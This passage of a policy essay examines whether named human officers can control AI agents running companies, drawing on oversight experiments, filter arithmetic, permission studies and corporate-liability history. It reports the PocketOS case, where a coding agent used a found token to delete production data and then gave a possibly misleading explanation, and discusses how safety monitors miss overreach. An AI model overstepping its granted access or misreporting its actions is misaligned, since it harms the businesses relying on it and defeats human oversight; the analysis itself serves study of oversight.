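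| Information | Company records, but no alerts | Records kept for authorities and courts | Some expertise required |
| Technical means | Not required, though losing access can end the company | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Time | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
| Freedom from reprisal | Disobeying instructions can create liability | No protection from dismissal | Not mentioned |

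The August change looks strongest on legal right, because a member of the administrative body shares in that body's powers. But a single member usually has only one vote. If the board has three members and two of them want the agents to continue, the qualified member can object but can't stop them. The law could solve this by letting the qualified member, acting alone, suspend the agents until the board meets, but Bullrich announced nothing that goes that far.

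A company could still provide what the law doesn't require. An automated lender that complied with SIMOSO might give its responsible human a pause function, a daily sample of loan decisions and a contract with two years' severance pay. That person would pass most of the tests. But another lender could also comply by paying a retired accountant to accept letters, and the two posts would look the same in the public register.

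Like Bullrich's speech, all three proposals treat control as though it followed from responsibility. They do help with Bensusán's objection, since an injured person would have somebody to sue, which is especially useful when a company has no shareholders and few assets. The proposals support the first premise of the argument for officer duties, that the law can reach a named officer, but they let the company decide how much power the officer has over the agents.

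### Separate companies for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* makes a case for AI-run companies that doesn't depend on a human supervisor. It starts from the difficulty of identifying which AI agent harmed someone, since agents can copy themselves, split up or disappear, and what looks like a single agent may be several models working together. The paper proposes "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each would hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, so a victim could trace an agent's actions to a company with assets and an owner.

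The paper also argues, more speculatively, that agents controlling a company's money would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might spend the money on something else. Over time each company would behave like a single actor, and the law could deter it with fines. This assumes that agents have fairly stable goals and care about keeping resources to pursue them. If the developer of a rented model can change those goals with an update, a fine for earlier conduct may have little effect on what the agents do afterward.

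Putting AI agents in a separate company could make them easier to override in one respect. Suppose the retail chain moves its purchasing agents into a subsidiary with its own bank account and £100,000. The agents can't spend more than the account holds unless somebody lends to the subsidiary. If they go wrong, the chain can freeze the account without closing its shops or halting the agents that set prices. Whoever controls the account has this power, and that may not be the officer named in the register. Freezing the account also stops only actions that cost money, so it would not stop an agent from sending customers' addresses to a stranger.

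The same arrangement can leave victims worse off. If the agents cause £2 million of harm, the subsidiary can pay at most £100,000, and limited liability normally protects the chain from the remaining £1.9 million. The chain therefore has a reason to keep little money in the subsidiary, and less reason to spend money on controls. Article 22 of SIMOSO would partly remedy this by requiring larger or riskier automated companies to insure against harm to others, but smaller ones would be exempt, however little money they had.

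The case against letting AI agents manage companies rests partly on managers' legal duties. Under Delaware's oversight duty, for example, a court can ask whether a human manager consciously ignored a warning, and a manager who did might lose money or reputation. Courts have no established way to decide whether an AI agent consciously ignored a warning, and an agent has no savings to lose. If agents replaced every human manager, the duty would apply to nobody. An agent may also handle an unforeseen situation badly, with no colleague able to step in.

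These are good reasons to keep a human above the agents, but they don't show that a ban on AI managers would put one there. A chain could comply by appointing a figurehead who adopts every proposal the agents make, and a regulator who checked only the company's register would see a firm under human management.

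## Whether a human supervisor can keep up with AI agents

Even if a company fills the legally required post with a capable officer, supplies a working stop control and promises not to punish its use, the officer must be able to notice trouble and act in time. That ability is the fourth premise of the argument for officer duties. Researchers doubted human supervisors long before AI agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does on its own, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Later studies found that people also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias.

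Much of that work concerned equipment such as autopilots, which do one job and show their state on instruments. AI agents do many jobs and describe their own work in fluent prose, so the earlier findings might not apply to them. Several teams have now tested people with agents directly.

### Experiments on people who supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked the testers for permission before it ran commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already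 answered 50 or more requests.

An automated filter, a second AI model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that the filter let through, so using both would have stopped 943, barely more than the filter alone.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the filter the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, and an officer who risked a fine or prison would probably read more carefully. But the threat of a fine seems unlikely to prevent fatigue by the fiftieth request of the day.

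More care seems to help when the supervisor can take time over each piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

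The participants usually could not tell when they had failed. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. These results give some support to a law that requires a qualified supervisor, provided that the qualification is in the work itself and not just in using agents.

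Participants noticed defects easily when a check failed and a comment pointed to the problem, but they stayed alert only briefly afterward. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people.

Better displays might make supervision easier, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, the agent worked out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite a human supervisor. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors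 faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### What governance staff say

These participants supervised one agent at a time, whereas staff who govern AI in large companies may oversee thousands. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives who help decide how their companies govern AI. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial reason to look for unmet needs.

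The practitioners described employees without technical training creating agents faster than anyone could list them. They found it difficult to keep a human in charge of every agent, and worried about agents that keep running indefinitely with no clear owner to stop them. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Nearly all of them wanted to start with an inventory of agents and their owners, without which an officer cannot choose which agents to watch.

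Some 80.2% of the executives surveyed rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as "highly critical". The second figure leaves out executives who rated oversight as only "critical", so the two figures don't show that executives prefer software to people.

Stopping an agent may also take longer than noticing that it has gone wrong. Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* reports a 2026 poll by the professional association ISACA of more than 600 European IT and business professionals. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Agents that take 500 actions an hour would take another 250 in that time. The workload is also growing. CIO Dive reports that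 technology chiefs surveyed by IBM expected to have 38% more agents by the following year.

### One officer and 12,000 actions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retail chain's agents take 12,000 actions a day and that 12 of these are harmful. The head of operations reviews actions for eight hours without a break and spends two minutes on each. That comes to 240 actions, or 2% of the total.

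If the officer picks actions at random, each harmful one has a 2% chance of being among them. The chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215

The officer works a full day and sees nothing harmful on nearly four days out of five. Reading everything would take 50 officers.

The usual remedy is to show people only the actions that matter. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Suppose a filter flags 200 actions a day, including 90% of the harmful ones. The officer can review all 200 in six hours and 40 minutes. If the officer recognises 80% of the harmful actions in that pile, the number caught each day is:

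12 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 8.6

Without the filter, an equally skilled officer would catch about one harmful action a week. The filter accounts for all of the improvement, and it also sets the limit on what the officer can achieve.

| Share of harmful actions the filter flags | Share of those the officer recognises | Harmful actions caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, random sample of 240 | 80% | 0.2 |
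| 90% | 80% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 100% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 80% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 100% | 6.0 |

A perfect officer with the weaker filter catches fewer harmful actions than an ordinary officer with the better one. The officer may also fail to notice that the filter has become worse. After reviewing the 200 flagged actions each day, the officer has time to check 40 of the 11,800 that the filter passed. If the filter misses 10% of the harmful actions, the officer will find a missed one about once every 246 working days. If an update quadrupled the misses, the officer would still find one only about every 12 weeks. A much faster test is to plant 100 harmful actions and count how many the filter flags.

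The assumption that the officer recognises 80% may be generous, because about 189 of the 200 flagged actions are harmless, which is between 17 and 18 false alarms for every real problem. An officer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would catch about 1.5 harmful actions a day. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the testers had no warning that a particular command looked suspicious.

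The chain could instead block everything the filter flags. That would stop 10.8 harmful actions a day, more than the officer and the filter stop together, but it would also stop 189 harmless ones. The officer's main contribution is therefore to let legitimate business through, which is useful but very different from catching the machine's mistakes.

Some existing filters raise far fewer false alarms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version of the company's filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If both rates held at the retail chain, the filter would flag about 58 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the officer would have eight minutes for each. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also built the filter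 for software work, not purchase orders, so both rates could differ at the chain.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to tidy up code is not permission to overwrite its history. Filters at the retail chain could make the same mistake about what the head of operations has authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects more generally that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

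Whoever builds and adjusts the filter now has more influence over which harmful actions go ahead than the person who reviews its output. At a firm that rents its agents, an engineer at the developer often builds and adjusts the filter. To have real authority, the named officer would need to see the filter's test results, set how cautious it is, and hear about changes before they take effect.

### The PocketOS deletion

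The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no time for review, so any protection had to come before or after it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the company's system.

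The agent deleted the storage volume using a token it had found, a digital key that let software act on PocketOS's account with its cloud provider, Railway. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete live data. Railway's system did not enforce the safety rules in the agent's instructions.

When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Many reports nevertheless treated it as a confession.

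Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Few officers would react faster, but the volume was already gone, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

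PocketOS got all of its data back. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters. The deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable but did not destroy every copy. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. PocketOS and its customers suffered days of disruption, but not the permanent loss Crane feared when he wrote his post.

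PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and Cursor could have prevented it by enforcing its rules outside the model. Crane says he could not have limited the token itself because Railway offered no way to restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab says the company did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its process did not make clear which kind to choose.

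Railway could also have given Crane time. The company waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its dashboard, but erased the volume immediately when software sent the same instruction directly. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have undone the deletion with more than 47 hours to spare.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions are fast or irreversible. At PocketOS a stop button would have been useless, but Railway could make the deletion reversible by changing its own software. When an action is irreversible only because of the system's design, a delay can help a supervisor more than any amount of vigilance. A delay doesn't help with actions that have to take effect at once, such as answering a customer.

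### Governing by limits instead of cases

Few directors of human organisations read every invoice, so it may seem unfair to judge an officer by how many actions they can review. On this view, an officer governs AI agents by deciding what they may do rather than by reviewing each action. IBM's *2026 tech leader study* (2026) argues that firms whose agents make thousands of decisions a day must build boundaries into the system, because control can no longer depend on human approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this to how organisations manage imperfect people, for example by giving each role only the permissions it needs and not letting one person both start and approve an important action.

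Limits still work when agents place more orders than an officer can review. If the retail chain's payment system refuses any order above £2,000 and any order that would take the day's total above £100,000, the agents can't spend more than £100,000 a day on orders, even if the officer is asleep and the filter is broken. The officer can also set the limits before the agents start, without having to keep pace with them. It is still uncertain whether people set good limits when they get the chance.

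Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI filter passed to them, which included all seven unwanted ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

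The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided every case and 54% for those with the filter. The difference from the filter group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them, and they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups.

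The experiment mostly shows how reluctant people are to set limits, since an "ask" rule is not really a limit. Their reluctance was partly reasonable. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without anyone having to review them, but they also blocked 11 that the task required. An officer could write narrower rules than the experiment's four broad categories allowed, and would know the business better than the participants knew their imaginary trip. The participants also had nothing real at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Still, an officer whose policy requires agents to seek approval for anything unusual has made the same choice as the participants, and will still have to review individual cases.

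Users of coding agents often make the opposite mistake and set limits that are far too loose. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites another Anthropic study, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, which may be justified most of the time, but limits are meant for the cases where it isn't.

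A permission can allow more than the officer intends, as in the PocketOS case, where Crane thought he had issued a narrow one. An officer can therefore govern by permissions only if someone has checked what each one allows. Permissions can also spread after the officer has approved them. One practitioner whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed described a hospital-type case in which an employee with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who doesn't have that access. The colleague can then reach the records through the agent.

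Agents can also cause harm while staying within their limits. If a lender's agents refuse borrowers who qualify, each refusal is a permitted action that no spending cap will stop. The officer could set an alarm for when refusals rise above their usual rate, but it would catch only a sudden change, not agents that had been refusing the wrong people from the start. Finding those mistakes requires someone to read a sample of cases carefully. Sampling works much better here than it did for the 12 harmful actions. If one in ten refusals is wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one mistake about 96% of the time.

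People may also supervise better when agents ask them to approve whole plans rather than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. Users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, so the gap doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous actions, but it does suggest that they read the plans. The retail chain could have its agents submit one purchasing plan each evening, with the quantities, suppliers and total cost, which the head of operations could read in twenty minutes. The payment system could then refuse any order that departs from the plan.

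This arrangement gives the officer real authority over purchasing only if the officer also decides what the payment system will refuse. In many firms the IT department issues the tokens and sets the caps, so a head of operations who has never seen the list of what the agents can do is relying on limits that IT chose.

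## Whether personal liability leads firms to build controls

The second premise of the argument for officer duties is that the prospect of sanction makes officers insist on control over AI agents. For example, a head of operations whose IT department sets the agents' limits would insist on being able to see and change those limits, and on having a stop function. This premise rests on deterrence theory, which holds that people take a precaution when it is less of a burden than the penalty they expect to avoid by taking it.

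Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis*, writes that when he ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements, being legally responsible for any harm kept him awake at night. It made him worry about risks that were on no checklist, make sure that bad news reached him early, and accept delays that cost money. He argues that a fine on the company is just another expense. However, his account is one successful founder's recollection. A founder can order a new safety test whenever he likes, whereas most named officers answer to a boss, work within a budget and have a bonus to consider.

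### The officer's calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. It would also slow the agents down, which would reduce sales and cost the officer $50,000 a year in bonus. After a disaster there is a 10% chance that the authorities sanction the officer, who would then lose $1 million that no insurance covers. The control reduces the officer's expected loss by:

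(0.02 − 0.005) × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $1,500 a year

An officer who gives up $50,000 to save $1,500 is $48,500 worse off, so a selfish officer leaves the control out. Now raise the chance of sanction to 80% and the uninsured loss to $5 million:

0.015 × 0.80 × $5,000,000 = $60,000 a year

The officer now comes out $10,000 ahead by adding the control. Neither change would have been enough alone, because the higher chance of sanction with the smaller loss is worth $12,000, and the larger loss with the lower chance is worth $7,500. To outweigh the $50,000 bonus, the chance of sanction multiplied by its size must exceed $50,000 ÷ 0.015, or about $3.3 million.

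Real officers don't decide purely by expected value. Someone who faces ruin may pay much more than the average loss to avoid it, and prison has no obvious dollar value. Officers also fear losing their jobs. If the board dismissed the officer after half of all disasters, at a cost of $2 million in future pay, the control would save the officer another $15,000 a year on average, even if no court were involved. But a board might dismiss the officer simply because the company had to pay for the disaster, so this part of the incentive doesn't depend on a duty that names the officer.

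The board can also stop counting the control against the officer's bonus, which is cheaper than any fine. Even the officer who saves only $1,500 by installing the control would then do so. A board whose company could lose $20 million in a disaster has good reason to make this change, since the control saves the company an average of $300,000 a year. Personal liability therefore adds most when the board hasn't noticed what its bonus scheme encourages, or knows but puts sales first.

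### How the threat loses force

The chance of sanction may be even lower than 10%. Investigators have to work out what went wrong, decide whom to pursue and prove the case, which takes time. Carlos Abarca, TSB's technology chief, was fined about five years after the bank's failed computer migration. An officer who discounts future money at 5% a year would value a $60,000 saving five years away at about $47,000. That is less than the lost bonus, so the officer would again leave the control out.

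Insurance and indemnity weaken the threat further. Many companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for lawyers and settlements but usually excludes proven fraud. Delaware law also lets a company reimburse an officer for legal costs, settlements and some fines if the officer acted in good faith. If a policy covers $4 million of the $5 million loss, the control saves the officer only $12,000 a year, even with an 80% chance of sanction.

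The other $48,000 goes to the insurer, which could offer a discount to firms that install the control. That would preserve the incentive, but the company usually pays the premium, so the officer may never notice the discount. The insurer also has to be able to tell a working control from one that is merely well described. The FCA partly preserves the manager's personal incentive by forbidding UK financial firms to pay a manager's fine or insure against it, although an insurer may still pay for the manager's defence.

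An officer also can't pay more than they have. If their entire wealth is $2 million, then even if they were sure to be fined all of it, the control would be worth only $30,000 a year to them. Raising the fine above $2 million adds no incentive, which is one reason officer duties often carry the threat of a ban or prison.

If a firm can choose its named officer, it can make this problem worse by choosing someone junior. When the UK's senior managers regime began in 2016, legal and compliance experts said that some bankers were avoiding senior posts and that some powerful bankers were playing down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. A junior officer has less to lose and less say over the budget, so the threat of liability falls on someone who couldn't fund the controls. Lawmakers can limit this by assigning the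 duty to a post that already carries power, such as chief executive.

Competition affects how much the control costs the officer. Some of the sales behind the officer's lost bonus may go to a rival whose agents run faster without the control. If the same duty binds the rival's officer, and each expects the other to comply, both firms lose fewer sales. Suppose the control then costs each officer only $10,000 in bonus. An 80% chance of losing $1 million is now enough to give the officer a reason to build it, because avoiding that chance is worth $12,000. A duty that covers a whole industry can therefore work with penalties that would be too small if it covered only one firm, unless the rival is abroad or is a start-up whose officer owns nothing.

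### What UK bankers reported

Most evidence on the UK regime comes from asking the people it covers. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk. The survey found less evidence of change among other staff. UK Finance represents the banks, and managers who are accountable for a bank's conduct are unlikely to say that nothing has improved.

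The first person punished under the regime was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whose penalties totalled £1.1 million, according to the journalist Huw Jones. Staley had tried to identify a whistleblower. His case gives other executives a reason to leave whistleblowers alone, but little indication of what happens to a manager who never builds a control.

For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began. Several said the regime had made decisions more conscientious, and some noticed clearer records. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. The interviewees disagreed about whether the low level of formal enforcement was a failure, since there would also be little to punish if the regime were preventing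 trouble. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), Hickman and Brener add that firms went into "over-drive" at first, but the regulators' focus has since moved on.

The interviewees mostly thought the regime had done little to deter people from senior jobs, despite warnings in 2016 that it would. However, they were unlikely to include anyone it had driven away for good. Both studies suggest that personal duties change how managers behave. Everyone agrees that documentation has improved, but keeping better records is also the easiest way for officers to protect themselves. Opinions can't establish whether the banks built controls that they would otherwise have gone without.

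### What happened when US executives had to sign the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and vouch for the controls behind them. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that Section 906 requires a further certification and sets criminal penalties for knowing or wilful violations. A firm cannot delegate either certification to junior staff.

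The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't tell a company which controls to have. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) points out that a company may keep a system its auditors consider significantly weak, as long as the company believes the system meets a general standard from 1977. Section 404 makes the company disclose the weaknesses and relies on investors and lawsuits to pressure it to fix them.

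The first test used share prices. In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered executives at large companies to certify their accounts under oath, and 688 of the companies had to do so by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found that investors barely reacted, whether a company certified or failed to. Bruce Haslem, who worked on the study, said investors had already distinguished the good companies from the bad (Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*).

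Banks were an exception. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 companies that own banks and estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1% more than market movements would predict. The effect was statistically significant only for those that certified at least five days early. Hirtle's explanation is that outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank owns, so they learn more from a sworn statement. Outsiders can't easily see into an AI-run operation either, so an officer's certificate might also reassure them. But a share price reflects what investors believe, so a figurehead's signature could raise it too, though the rise might not last once something went wrong.

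Managers can make profits look better through accruals, which are bookkeeping estimates, or through real decisions such as delaying maintenance. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) examined both methods using 87,217 yearly observations of 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. Accrual manipulation rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and then fell. Real manipulation, which costs shareholders more, fell until the Act and then rose, perhaps because it is harder to detect. An officer who has to certify a report on AI agents could similarly improve what the report measures while the problems move elsewhere.

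Later researchers have disputed this. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the conclusions, but had mixed success in replicating the original results and found that the trends depended on some choices of method. Espahbodi, Espahbodi and colleagues (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, used data from 1996 to 2018 and found that real manipulation fell after the reforms, while accrual manipulation fell at first but later returned to its old level. When they removed five variables describing each firm's performance and strategy, some of their measures showed real manipulation rising again. The dispute is largely about how to estimate what a company would have spent without manipulation.

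The effect of the executives' signatures is even harder to isolate, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and gave independent directors control over hiring auditors, and the scandals that preceded it would have frightened executives anyway. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seems to have improved, but that the research on what caused the improvement is weak.

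*The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) separates the effect of section 404 from that of the rest of the Act. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million were exempt from section 404, though their executives still had to certify the accounts. The threshold was largely arbitrary, so firms just above and below it were much alike. The study covers 752 corrections to published accounts at 410 firms. After the Act, exempt firms became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive within a year of admitting an error, while firms that had to comply in full became 26% less likely to.

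Pozner and colleagues think that the stricter rules made a company look respectable, so it had less need to restore its reputation by dismissing its chief executive. They found no such effect for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts, which suggests that the dismissals of chief executives were partly for show. If this carries over to AI-run operations, a regulator's approval of a firm's controls could protect the chief executive after an accident, whether or not the controls had worked.

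*How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (Pozner, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) also reports that the certification rule had not led to successful prosecutions. Yet companies that corrected their accounts had become much more likely overall to replace their chief executives. The law seems to have changed what people expected of a company in trouble, and boards imposed the penalty. Officer duties could therefore have some effect even if prosecutors never enforced them, but a board that wants to impress the public may dismiss whoever is most visible.

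Companies spent heavily on controls after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mainly because of section 404. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that companies may have designed those controls more to satisfy auditors than to work. A firm with AI agents might likewise prefer keeping a complete log of approvals to running a drill that tests whether staff can stop the agents, because the drill would lose sales and might fail.

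### The incentive to defer

Fear of liability can lead officers to seek more control or just better paperwork. But if AI agents usually do better than people, officers may also have a legal reason not to override them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a tax-preparation company whose algorithm updates itself when the tax code changes. Directors might at first need human specialists to double-check the updates. Fagan argues that once the algorithm outperforms the specialists, the directors could meet their duties just by making sure it continues to do so, perhaps by keeping the software up to date.

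An officer who follows a system with a better record than any human looks careful even when the result is bad. An officer who overrules it and turns out to be wrong looks reckless. Suppose that a regulator punishes 5% of the harmful decisions that officers leave alone and 30% of harmful overrides, with the same fine for both. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is wrong in a particular case, and assume that a mistake either way does equal harm. The officer ought to override whenever *p* is above 50%. An officer who cares only about the fine will override when:

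*p* × 0.05 > (1 − *p*) × 0.30

An officer gains by overriding the agent only if *p*, the probability that the agent is wrong, is above 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. An officer who is 80% sure that the agent is wrong therefore leaves the decision alone. Doubling the fine doesn't help, because it doubles the expected fine for overriding as well as for not overriding. The regulator would have to judge both kinds of mistake by what the officer knew at the time.

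Fagan's argument is also about average performance. An agent can beat every specialist over a year and still be wrong about a branch that the officer knows will close on Friday. A legal standard based only on whether the agents outperform people overall would discourage officers from using what they know in these cases.

Courts don't yet accept that following the AI is enough to meet an officer's duties. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues that managers could breach their duties by relying on AI too much or by failing to use it where it is commonplace and clearly better. He adds that statutes letting directors rely in good faith on experts don't cover AI tools. He also cites a 2026 Australian judgment, *ASIC v Bekier*, which said that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". The court was discussing directors who read AI summaries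 of board papers, so the remark doesn't settle when an officer should overrule an agent. Fagan describes where the law may go if agents keep improving. Meanwhile, an officer takes a risk either by overruling the agent or by leaving it alone, and leaving it alone will often look less risky.

### Whom to hold liable

Tsetis wants the law to hold AI leaders personally liable when they release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators, but not for every failure. He has invested in AI developers including Anthropic and xAI, so the rule would bind the leaders of companies he has backed. His best point is that these leaders can gain billions from a risky decision while risking nothing personally.

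That point also shows a limit of fines. In the earlier example, an officer with $50,000 at stake had to face an expected sanction of $3.3 million to be deterred. For a founder who would gain $50 million a year by leaving out the same control, the figure would be $3.3 billion, so only prison or a ban could plausibly work. A rule that depends on what leaders know also rewards ignorance, since a leader might decide not to commission the test that would reveal the danger. Punishing leaders who underfund their safety teams would partly address this problem, but a court would then have to decide how much funding is enough.

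In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin expects the law to move away from personal liability and hold companies directly liable for harm, with managers' personal fault playing a marginal role. As AI takes over more decisions, harm will often not result from a single human mistake, and a rule that requires one will either fail or hold the wrong person liable. Petrin writes that the law would eventually judge managers only by the systems and safeguards they put in place.

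One objection to relying on company liability is that the officer who decides whether to install a control earns a bonus, while shareholders pay the company's fine. Petrin could answer that shareholders can make the board change the bonus, and that a company has more money than an officer to compensate victims. That answer works for a solvent company with an attentive board, but it is weak for a subsidiary that holds £100,000 and lets its AI agents handle millions. Petrin also leaves managers responsible for building safeguards, which is much of what supporters of officer duties want.

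Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes prosecuting the company. His model is a UK offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for the organisation's benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Under his proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company could avoid conviction by proving it took reasonable precautions. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and could deter useful work.

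This offence would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, and a court could order a convicted company to build a compliance programme under supervision. Such an order comes closer to producing a control than fining an officer does. But Slabe expects few convictions and relies on the threat to change how firms behave, so his proposal faces the same problem of rare enforcement. It could also reward controls that look reasonable on paper. The offence would not cover a retail chain that rents its agents, because the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system.

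In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that liability for humans or their companies is enough on its own. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Punishing Wal-Mart is useful if a manager encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it by screening or supervision. Otherwise the law needs to deter the employee directly, because Wal-Mart can't read the employee's mind or watch every move. Likewise, people who use AI agents with due care often can't predict what the agents will do, and checking every decision would cost more than the agents are worth. In those cases, larger fines would not prevent more harm.

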